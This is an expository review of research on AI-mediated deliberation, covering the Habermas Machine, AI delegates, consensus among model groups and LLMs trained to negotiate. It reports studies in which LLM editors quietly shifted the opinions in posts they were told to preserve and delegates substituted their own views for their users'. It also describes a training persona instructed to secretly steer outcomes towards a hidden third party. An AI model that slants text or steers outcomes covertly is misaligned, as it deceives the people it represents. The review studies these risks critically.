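The reward model learned from each person's comparisons between pairs of statements, which show only the gaps between that person's scores. If 3 were added to all of one person's scores, they would fit the data equally well. The same statement would still have the highest average score, but a different one might have the highest product or minimum. Converting the scores to rankings removes these arbitrary levels, along with any real information about who cares most.

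### Tests against human mediators

For the 2024 study, Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them through an online crowdsourcing platform. An LLM generated the questions from examples written by the researchers, who removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments.

Researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, choosing one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received instructions and were promised a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the system, without a round of critiques, and preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time.

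This is a modest lead over motivated amateurs, and it doesn't show how the system would compare with professional mediators. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still agreed more with the system's statements after a statistical correction for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged these statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but its ratings showed no significant difference in whether they included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues put more emphasis on speed, since the system writes a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

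The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. In three batches, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. People might favour a revision simply because it comes later or because they worked on it. To check for this, the researchers ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. Participants ranked statements higher when they came from a version of the system that had received the critiques than when they came from one that hadn't.

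The 2022 experiments had already shown that the statements depend on the opinions of the particular group. In some trials, the researchers left out the opinions of one or two of the five group members without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than the members whose opinions the system had used, though both rated its quality similarly.

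### What reduced division

The researchers measured division by asking people before and after the session which side of each question they were on. They defined group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one has an agreement of 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first batch, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. But people reported moving closer to the group's opinion in only 30 per cent of rounds, and no change in 60 per cent.

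Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their level of agreement didn't change. So seeing other people's views was not enough to reduce division. But these participants read five paragraphs and didn't discuss them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the system reduces division more than a good discussion would. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from this kind of mediation, whether a person or an AI drafts the statement.

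The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. They called this a virtual citizens' assembly, although it had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage. The improvements in agreement were similar. The researchers also found some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, for example, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

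Tessler and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributed. In their 2026 paper, they report that the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings together with the vote, contributed most to the groups' approval. In the 2022 tests, by contrast, training the LLM on highly rated statements had raised agreement more than selecting among its drafts.

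The ablation measured how much the reward model and the LLM's training contributed, so it is weak evidence for the Schulze method in particular. Since the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference in 2022, screening drafts for predicted support may matter more than which rule is used to screen them.

### How much weight minorities received

To estimate how much minority opinions influenced the group statements, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. Treating these numbers as coordinates, they drew a line for each question from a text that disagreed with a proposal to one that agreed, and located each opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best accounted for the group statement's position.

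Suppose minority opinions average 0.2 on this line and majority opinions average 0.8. A statement that gives the minority a weight w lies at

0.2w + 0.8(1 − w).

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29, which would put the statement in the example at 0.63. The revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36, which would put it at 0.58. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, and that the revision moves towards the minority after the minority objects.

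This is good evidence that critiques affect the text, but the measure is rough. An opinion's position on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in people's own ratings of where they stood. The measure also captures which side a text leans towards, but may miss whether the text includes the minority's reasons.

People's opinions tended to move towards the majority view. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Minority members may have found the majority's arguments persuasive once a statement had also acknowledged their own, or they may have given in. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The study also found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority.

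### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some political theorists object to the system's purpose. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system overemphasises agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions. Volpe accepts in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* that AI can benefit deliberation, but raises concerns about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it involves. Critics also dispute the name, because they read Habermas as caring about people giving each other reasons and answering them, which members of these groups never do.

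The 2022 version went wrong in one example, where three people considered whether to lower road speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. Another opposed changing the higher limits but wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The system's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It also proposed stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement, written on behalf of the whole group, kept some of the first person's reasons but rejected the policy they were meant to support.

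In 2026, Tessler and colleagues replied that common ground can consist of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't all believe them. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for further debate or a vote. They say that the system's statements are proposals and should not be binding policies.

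This only partly answers the objection, because the system selects statements that it predicts group members will agree with. A statement that honestly records a disagreement reaches the group only if members are likely to rank it highly. A user could explicitly ask for such statements, and some other systems publish several statements instead of one. If a council or company uses the system to announce what "the public" thinks, readers may not realise that the people who endorsed a statement merely found it acceptable.

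The 2026 paper points out that privacy may let people speak more freely, because nobody else in the group can judge them. It also acknowledges that the procedure gives them little chance to build trust and empathy, which may affect whether they carry out what they agreed. This drawback matters more for neighbours who have to live with each other afterwards than for strangers who answer a one-off consultation.

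Another approach is to find a text that a majority prefers to the status quo. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) represents texts as points in a space and assumes each participant prefers texts closer to their ideal. A mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a text between their positions, weighted by their sizes. In the basic version, members join the new coalition if its text is closer to their ideal than the status quo is, and the process stops when one coalition contains a majority. In simulations with invented participants and sentences about global warming, the best mediator had an LLM write ten possible compromises and chose the one nearest the weighted average. It needed 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 41.8 for a mediator that proposed random sentences. Using the status quo as a fallback gives the procedure something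 like a disagreement point, which the Habermas Machine lacks. But stopping at a majority can exclude people unnecessarily. In the paper's example, B and C agree on a text 1 away from each of their ideals, and the process ends without consulting A. The given distances imply that this text is at most 4 from A's ideal, while the status quo is 9 away, so A would have accepted it too.

### From five people to a thousand

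The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of up to five people, but its designers hope it could serve hundreds or thousands. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking the approval of a very large group might lead to short, bland statements. A statement that says very little is the least likely to draw objections from a thousand people. It would also be hard to check whether a statement reflected a thousand opinions.

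One proposed solution is hierarchical aggregation. A thousand residents would form 100 online tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The system would then look for common ground among the statements of ten tables at a time, producing ten new statements. Finally, it would look for common ground among those ten. Participants could read the statements at every level and check what had happened to their views.

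The proposal makes checking easier, but it could filter out minority views. Suppose 30 per cent of the residents hold a certain view and the organisers assign tables at random. Those residents would form a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table's statement reported only its majority's view, the other 95 or so statements would omit this view, and it would probably disappear at the next level. It could survive if each statement represented minority views in proportion, as the first statements did in the 2024 experiments. Tessler and colleagues call for more tests of hierarchical aggregation.

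*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared how 18 LLMs summarise many opinions at once, using 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people rated sample summaries, and the researchers used these ratings to train a judge model that scores summaries from 0 to 1. Average scores improved as the number of opinions in the input rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

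For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Every LLM's summaries represented the people who answered yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 LLMs differed by 0.07 in overall score.

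The researchers then used a program to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not their writers thought so. The writers were mostly different people from those in the earlier group, but summaries represented them less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, there was almost no gap.

Some of this may be reasonable, since a proportional summary would spend fewer words on rare views. The judge model is also imperfect, and its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, though this was better than the best general-purpose LLM's correlation of about 0.20. The LLMs in this test also wrote ordinary summaries, without the Habermas Machine's predicted votes and critiques. Critiques raised the weight of minorities in groups of five, where one objection is a fifth of the feedback, but it is unknown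 whether they would do so where one objection is a thousandth of the feedback.

### Misread and insincere participants

A member can also lose influence if the reward model predicts their ranking incorrectly, even though every predicted ranking gets an equal vote. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say this may be more likely for people who write in non-standard English, struggle to express their views, or belong to groups that are rare in the training data.

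Members' votes and critiques provide some protection, but members can vote only on statements that have already won a simulated election. If the model wrongly predicts one person's preferences, that person's view may be neglected in all of these statements. The food charity's system carried the same risk, and its participants did not get a second vote of their own.

The 2026 paper suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct any mistakes. The system could also ask a question when its prediction of someone's preferences is uncertain, or use a voting method that accounts for this uncertainty. These remedies seem practical for five people and 16 statements, though checking the rankings would use some of the time the system is supposed to save.

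Participants may also misstate their views on purpose. The system assumes that they write sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some might learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. Rankings prevent people from exaggerating how strongly they prefer a statement, but people can still exaggerate in their opinions and critiques, which are free text. Critiques seem to draw the revised statement towards the people who object, so a member who noticed this would have a reason to object more strongly than they feel. Parties to a real dispute might gain a lot from doing this, unlike volunteers in a paid experiment.

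### When the mediator has a slant

A biased drafter could distort the result even if every participant were sincere. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in the citizens' assembly, where opinion had shifted on several questions. They found no significant link between how far the statements leaned towards one side and how many people in the group moved to that side. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test compares groups, so it could miss a slant that affected all of them equally.

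*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. Nine LLMs drafted or improved social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the voice and meaning of the human originals. All the models shifted the opinions expressed in a consistent direction on many topics, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. These shifts only partly matched the opinions the models gave when asked directly, so asking a model for its views does not reliably predict how it will edit other people's.

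Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to study how such edits could affect a social network. Opinions range from 0 to 1. If someone's opinion is x, other people see the edited version

y = mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the position towards which the AI pulls opinions, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. At each step, people adopt a weighted average of their original opinion and the edited opinions of their neighbours. In effect, the AI acts as an extra neighbour who never changes its mind.

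Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, gives their original opinion a weight of 0.2, and uses an AI with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.53. But people respond to the edited opinions, and the AI then edits their responses, so everyone ends up at about 0.59. The total shift is almost three times the shift from a single edit. Simulations on data from real social networks also showed amplification, though the study did not include an experiment with people.

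The system's operator can also introduce a slant, deliberately or not. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature of the social network X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to posts. On abortion, Grok's added context supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions.

The Habermas Machine protects people more than these features do, because they can criticise its text and vote on it. It also rewrites their views only twice, which leaves less room for amplification. Hierarchical aggregation would add more rewrites. With the same invented numbers, a group position of 0.5 would become 0.53 after the first level, 0.56 after the second and 0.58 after the third. Critiques at each level could correct this, but only if people noticed changes of about 0.03 at a time.

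## AI delegates that deliberate in people's place

The Habermas Machine still takes its users' time and attention, and few people could use it for every public decision that affects them. One proposal is to give each person a delegate, an AI agent that states or defends the preferences of that person, called its principal. The food charity's voter models were a simple version of this, since they could rank options but not argue. A delegate built on an LLM can also object to a draft or propose a new one, so it can make more kinds of mistakes.

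### Writing someone else's critique

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to act as people's delegates in one step of the Habermas Machine's procedure, the critique of the draft statement. People still wrote their own opinions. Each delegate saw the question, the draft, the person's opinion, and the opinions and critiques that person had written on other questions. Those earlier responses helped far more than facts such as age, region and party, which added almost nothing once the model had the responses. The delegate could comment on the draft but could not accept or reject the revised statement.

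The data came from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. The researchers trained models of two sizes, both small by current standards, and tested them on 462 people and a set of questions the models had not seen.

In one example, a participant supported a tax on large fortunes but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people away. The smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. The larger model also agreed, but repeated the warning. The smaller model's critique sounds like something a participant might write, but it would have left out this participant's objection.

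To measure the effect on outcomes, the researchers gave the delegates' critiques to the mediator and used another model to predict how much each principal would agree with the revised statement. Replacing one person or the whole group with trained delegates lowered predicted agreement little or not at all, while untrained models lowered it significantly.

In a second test, an LLM compared the revised statements with those based on people's real critiques. The smallest untrained model fell 30 per cent short of the best possible score when it replaced everyone, but only 13 per cent short when it replaced one person. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If so, replacing one person is a weak test, because a delegate can score well even if its critique is nonsense.

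No participant judged what the delegates wrote. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest evidence. They intend the models to simulate decision procedures, not to replace people in them.

### Three standards of faithful representation

The strictest standard is that the delegate match the principal's words. If π(u | x) is the probability that the principal says u in situation x, the delegate must say u in x with the same probability, for every u and x. This is too strict, since a faithful delegate needn't reproduce the principal's spelling mistakes.

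Jarrett and colleagues prefer to match the principal's effect on the outcome. Writing ω for the final outcome and g(ω) for its value to the participants, this requires

E[g(ω) | the principal takes part] = E[g(ω) | the delegate takes part]

for every decision procedure under consideration. They measure a delegate's unfaithfulness by the largest gap between the two sides across those procedures.

Checking a delegate in a single case is not enough, because the effect of a wrong vote depends on how the others vote. Suppose a delegate votes yes on a plan its principal opposes, and four other people also vote. The plan passes either way if those four split three to one in favour, but the mistake decides the result if they split two to two. Even a delegate that always produced the right outcome could fail a principal who wanted their opposition recorded.

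Under a third standard, the delegate agrees to a proposal only if its principal would accept it after learning the relevant facts, hearing the other parties and having time to think. This standard suits deliberation best, because deliberation is supposed to change minds. It is also the hardest to test, because the principal hasn't formed this considered view when the delegate needs it, and the view might depend on which arguments the principal heard first.

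Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, studied a related idea from political theory, the trustee, who acts on their own judgment of people's interests instead of repeating their wishes. An LLM estimated how good a yes or no vote would be for a voter in the short and the long term. In one version, the score for each vote was

U = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value.

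If a yes vote scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote scores 60 and 50, the trustee votes yes whenever α is below 0.5. The model supplies all four estimates and the designer chooses α, so the voter controls neither.

The researchers compared these votes with plain predictions of how 100 invented American voters would vote. On policies that divide experts, Claude Sonnet's predictions matched the model's own default opinion 57 per cent of the time. With a heavy weight on the long term, agreement with the model's default opinion rose to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

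Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent. But the models' defaults matched the experts' view on all of these policies, so the test can't show whether the votes moved because of better judgment or the models' own opinions. And since the voters were invented, none of them could reflect and then say whether the trustee was right.

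### Habermolt's standing delegates

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where delegates take part in deliberations while their users are away. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns. It wakes at intervals the user has set, joins deliberations if it judges its memory sufficient for them, and writes an opinion. Users can also send their delegate to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them on the topic before joining.

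The delegate is instructed to write two to four sentences, opening with a clear position. It must not hedge or present both sides, but if the memory gives no clear signal, it should say so. The delegate can also read everyone's opinions, propose a group statement, and rank all the proposals. The winning statement is chosen using the Schulze method, as in the Habermas Machine.

The result stands until the rankings change, and no delegate or user has to accept it. When a new proposal arrives, the system places it in the middle of each existing ranking, and delegates can move it when they next run. Users can edit anything their delegate has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its actions that might misrepresent them.

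When Low and colleagues wrote, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations. They had no direct measure of faithfulness, so they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical in meaning. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

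This suggests that when the model lacks information about a user, its output reflects its own view instead. But the comparison uses only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who ask for an interview may already have more distinctive views.

Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many may never have read what their delegate wrote. Those who did object often wanted a weaker claim, such as calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The ban on hedging probably contributes to this overstatement. A correction can update the memory for future deliberations, but it doesn't fix similar mistakes in earlier ones.

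The researchers also used two LLM judges to compare the site's winning statements with statements produced in nine other ways, across ten deliberations. One judge rated the site's winners as representing the delegates better than a plain LLM summary in 62 per cent of its clear verdicts, and the other did so in 93 per cent. But the judges gave the winners only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from an LLM instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

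Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific, but their two judges disagreed about this. One preferred the specific statement to the plain summary in 26 per cent of clear verdicts, and the other did in 87 per cent. Both assessed representation using the delegates' memories and opinions, so neither could detect a delegate that had misunderstood its user.

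### Whether principals are good judges of their delegates

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people in the United States tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the person debated with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an AI delegate interviewed the person and debated for them. In the third, an AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone.

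Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. The delegate closed just over half the gap between the single AI and taking part directly, and 68 per cent of it on a separate satisfaction questionnaire. People found the delegate about as fair as taking part themselves. But each group had only one human member, so the study can't show how people feel when they lose to somebody else's delegate.

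Some principals might have reason to complain about the outcome. In 5,947 simulated debates with invented principals, a delegate pulled the budget further towards its principal's wishes if the principal told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Delegates also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models tested. None of these advantages requires strategic misreporting. A principal can simply ask for a stubborn delegate, but if everyone does, the delegates may stop finding compromises.

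A person's approval of their agent is also weak evidence that it represents them faithfully. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent them on household energy. Each person corrected a description of themselves, tested their agent on sample questions and refined it. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

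Fell then put new questions to the people and the agents separately, and their answers ranged from near-complete agreement to near-complete disagreement. The agents always took a side, but people sometimes took neither. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce, every agent that took the opposite side from its principal was in favour, a pattern visible only by comparing several agents.

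Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. This complicates judging an agent by whether people accept its answers after reflection, because it is hard to tell whether these participants thought more carefully or merely adopted the model's view.

### Groups of models agree too often

If delegates talk only to each other, the people they represent also depend on how groups of models behave. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined how such groups behave using records of 100 groups that had discussed the Wason selection task. In the standard version, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The right answer is the vowel and the odd number. About 11 per cent of participants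 started with the right answer, and 33 per cent ended with it.

Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's initial answer and told it to defend that answer. The agents could speak or pass before giving their final answers. All the agents ran on one DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. The table shows the percentage of groups whose members all ended with the same answer.

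| | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51 | 85 | 96 |
| All 100 groups | 24 | 86 | 96 |
| Same puzzle with unfamiliar words on the cards | – | 80 | 99 |
| Agents can't see each other's messages | – | 31 | 91 |

The first row gives the fairest comparison. About a fifth of the people never posted, and the records keep their last known answers, which makes human groups look more divided than they were. In the 45 groups, the gaps are 34 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 49) and 44 points (30 to 59). Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a different correction, based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave almost identical gaps.

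Groups could agree and still be wrong. When the cards had unfamiliar words, 74 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. The last row suggests that the two modes agree for different reasons. Chat-mode agents mostly needed to see each other's messages to agree, whereas reasoning-mode agents usually reached the same answer separately. Discussion adds little when delegates, like these reasoning-mode agents, would have agreed without it.

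### Agents in groups with people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 that mixed people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members met a random partner, and both described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more if the two were more similar. People knew that a partner might be an AI. The researchers measured how similar descriptions were across the whole group at the end.

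| Share of agents (%) | People in the group | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75 | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents in a group adapted to the people and slightly strengthened agreement. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, they and the people favored different descriptions. At three quarters, the group agreed again, but on the kind of description the agents used.

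When agents made up 12.5 per cent of the group, the final descriptions used words like "rabbit" and "sit", but at 75 per cent they used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The score for comparing the shape to something in the real world fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the words' average concreteness fell from 2.99 to 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. People in the group with 75 per cent agents were also less likely to say they agreed with the final description.

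The differences in wording are large, but each row of the table describes a single group. Members copied one another, so an early chance use of "rabbit" could have shaped a whole group's result. The statistical tests nevertheless assume that the descriptions are independent. The participants were also recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have made them more likely to borrow an agent's phrasing.

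### From puzzles to disputes about values

The Wason task has a right answer, which could make models converge more than they would on a moral question. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) offers more relevant evidence, from 2,788 people in the United States who discussed 107 contested statements in groups of four, and from models playing the same people. The statements included "Euthanasia can be justified", but some were factual, such as one about astrology. Without training on real conversations, the model groups again converged more than the human groups did. Such training reduced the gap, but the models still changed their opinions differently from people.

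Shao's own small test of a value question suggests the opposite. Twenty students in Japan discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the discussion closed most of the gap between those who had looked for jobs and those who hadn't. When AI agents simulated the discussion, they closed only about a third as much of the gap in two of three versions. The test had only five groups and one run per version, so it is weak evidence against the much larger study, but it is a reason not to assume that models always agree too much.

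The description game is further from a dispute about values. Any description of the shape was as good as another, and the players earned money by matching, so they lost nothing by giving way. People would probably resist more if adopting the other side's words meant giving up something they cared about.

The drift towards abstraction seems more likely to carry over, because it also appeared among Fell's agents, which spoke for people on real policy questions. One participant opposed an energy proposal because a sick child might not be able to get warm, while their agent supported it and asked for "strong transparency and safeguards". In a dispute over whether to build a road through a sacred site, delegates could all endorse "respect for the land" while the people they represented still disagreed about the road.

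## Language models trained to negotiate

Most AI delegates run on general-purpose models not trained to negotiate, and groups of such models tend to agree too easily. Some researchers now train LLMs specifically to negotiate. Bargaining software is much older than LLMs, and its classic procedure is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The monotonic concession protocol

*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a protocol in which two programs each propose a deal at the same time. In every later round, each program either repeats its proposal or concedes by proposing a deal that gives the other program more. The talks succeed once one program's proposal gives the other at least as much as that other program's own proposal would. If neither program concedes in a round, the talks fail and both get zero.

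The protocol leaves open who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed an answer in 1930, which measures each party's willingness to risk a breakdown:

(uᵢ(own proposal) − uᵢ(other's proposal)) / uᵢ(own proposal)

Each party's figure is what it would lose by giving in, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. The party with the lower figure concedes just enough that the other party has the lower figure in the next round.

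Suppose A and B are negotiating over three possible deals. The first is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, the second is worth 7 and 6, and the third is worth 3 and 9. Each party opens by proposing its favourite.

| Round | A proposes | B proposes | A's willingness to risk breakdown | B's willingness to risk breakdown | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First deal | Third deal | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/9 = 0.78 | A |
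| 2 | Second deal | Third deal | 4/7 = 0.57 | 3/9 = 0.33 | B |

In round 1, each would lose 7 by giving in, but A would lose 10 from a breakdown and B only 9, so A moves to the second deal. In round 2, B would lose more from a breakdown than by giving in, and by a wider margin than A would, so B also moves to the second deal, and they agree.

The second deal also has the highest product of utilities, 42 against 20 and 27. Rearranging Zeuthen's comparison shows that the party whose proposal has the lower product always concedes, so two parties who follow the strategy reach the Nash bargaining solution. A program that knew everyone's scores could pick that deal immediately. Endriss describes a one-round version that comes close to doing so, but wonders why anyone would agree to use it, whereas gradual concessions at least resemble how people bargain.

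The procedure has several weaknesses. Each side has to know how much the other values every deal, and a side can gain by lying. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) gives the example of two postal workers, Ann and Bob, who both have letters for the same two addresses. One address is 2 kilometres from the post office, and the other is 1 kilometre away in another direction. If each worker takes one address, the one who goes to the nearer address walks 4 kilometres less and the other walks 2 less, so a coin toss saves each of them 3 on average. If Bob hides his letter for the nearer address, maximising the Nash product always assigns him that address, because the longer trip would appear to save him nothing. He delivers the hidden letter on the same trip and saves 4 kilometres.

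With three or more parties, it is also unclear what counts as a concession. Endriss lists seven definitions, including raising the other parties' total utility, the lowest utility among them, or the product of their utilities. A designer who picks one of these three is again choosing among the sum, maximin and Nash rules.

Zeuthen's principle is still in use. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026), for example, applies it to reorganising the parts of large computer programs. An LLM can negotiate without scores or a list of possible deals, and it can propose one that nobody had listed. But without scores, no formula can determine who should concede, so researchers need some other way to tell the model whether it negotiated well.

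### Training a model against a copy of itself

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, used AI judges for this. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas, of which 40 per cent concerned personal relationships, 30 per cent high-stakes professional decisions and 30 per cent everyday etiquette. In one, a hospital has a single ventilator left and two critical patients. The researchers also created 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that always wants the cheapest option and one that wants to invest in the best. Training then worked as follows:

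1. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, receive a dilemma and a pair of opposed personas. One copy learns, and the other is a frozen version of the same model.
2. The copies talk for up to seven turns each. Their instructions are to pursue their own persona's aim, take account of the other's, and promote a value called Collective Agency.
3. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether both copies have accepted the same concrete plan. Vague principles, agreeing to disagree and grudging surrender do not count.
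4. If they have agreed, the learning copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they run out of turns, the score is 0.

The program runs eight dialogues for each dilemma. It subtracts the group's average score from each dialogue's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes the learning copy more likely to use similar words in future negotiations, and a negative result makes it less likely. The adjustment applies only to the dialogue, not the write-up, because the researchers wanted to change how the model negotiates.

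They compared the trained model with the original Qwen model and with a version trained for Collective Agency on ordinary requests, such as planning a family holiday, with no negotiation. The test used 100 new dilemmas with new personas, plus 100 open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer when the order was reversed. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that the first-named model won when the models chose their words with some randomness.

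| | Resolving the conflict | Collective Agency, dilemmas | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 63.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Negotiation-trained against value-trained | 72.8 | 51.4 | 40.4 |
| Value-trained against original | 41.8 | 58.0 | 68.7 |

Without the randomness, the negotiation-trained model's win rate at resolving conflicts fell to 57.1 per cent against the original model and 67.7 per cent against the value-trained model.

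As the last row shows, training on the value alone made the model worse at resolving conflicts than it had been before, often because its proposals were impractical. The negotiation-trained model avoided this, but it is unclear why. Unlike the value-trained model, it had practised on dilemmas much like those in the test, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the dialogue from those of the dilemmas, the personas and the training method.

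During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of turns fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The model mostly learned to avoid bad outcomes. The lowest score in each group of dialogues rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest scores were near 5 from early on.

### What the score rewards

Some of the same researchers had proposed Collective Agency as a value in earlier work. Its four aspects are knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, and the judge's instructions define it as "the infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". The judge sees both personas but is not asked to check whether either got what it wanted, so both parties could be happy with a plan that scores 2 or reject one that scores 5.

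The instructions also tell the judge to reward "synthesis, not balance-by-compromise". A plan in which each side gives something up may therefore score lower than one that promises everybody more. This makes sense when a plan can give everybody more, but no plan can do that when two patients need the only ventilator.

The scores are unreliable. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the dialogues under the same instructions, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini only 28 per cent of the time, and the correlation between the two was 0.24. Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that training needs only the right ranking, and that dialogues scored higher by one model were also scored higher by the other on average. But GPT-5.2's average score was 3.22 for dialogues that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3, and only 3.58 for those it had scored 5. Since training compares individual dialogues, much of what it rewarded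 would not match GPT-5.2's scores.

Scoring deadlock as zero can also make training discourage refusing a coercive plan more than accepting one. Suppose that six of eight dialogues end in plans that score 4. One ends in a plan that scores 1, the score for plans that rely on coercion or dependency. In the last, the learning copy refuses such a plan and the talks fail, which scores 0. After the adjustment for the group, the good plans get +0.57, the coercive plan −1.38 and the refusal −2.03.

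Such cases may be rare, since only about 3 per cent of the training dialogues failed. But one persona was instructed to secretly steer the outcome towards an unmentioned third party, and a person who noticed this would have good reason to walk away. The judge's rule against grudging surrender offers little protection, because a model can learn to give in politely.

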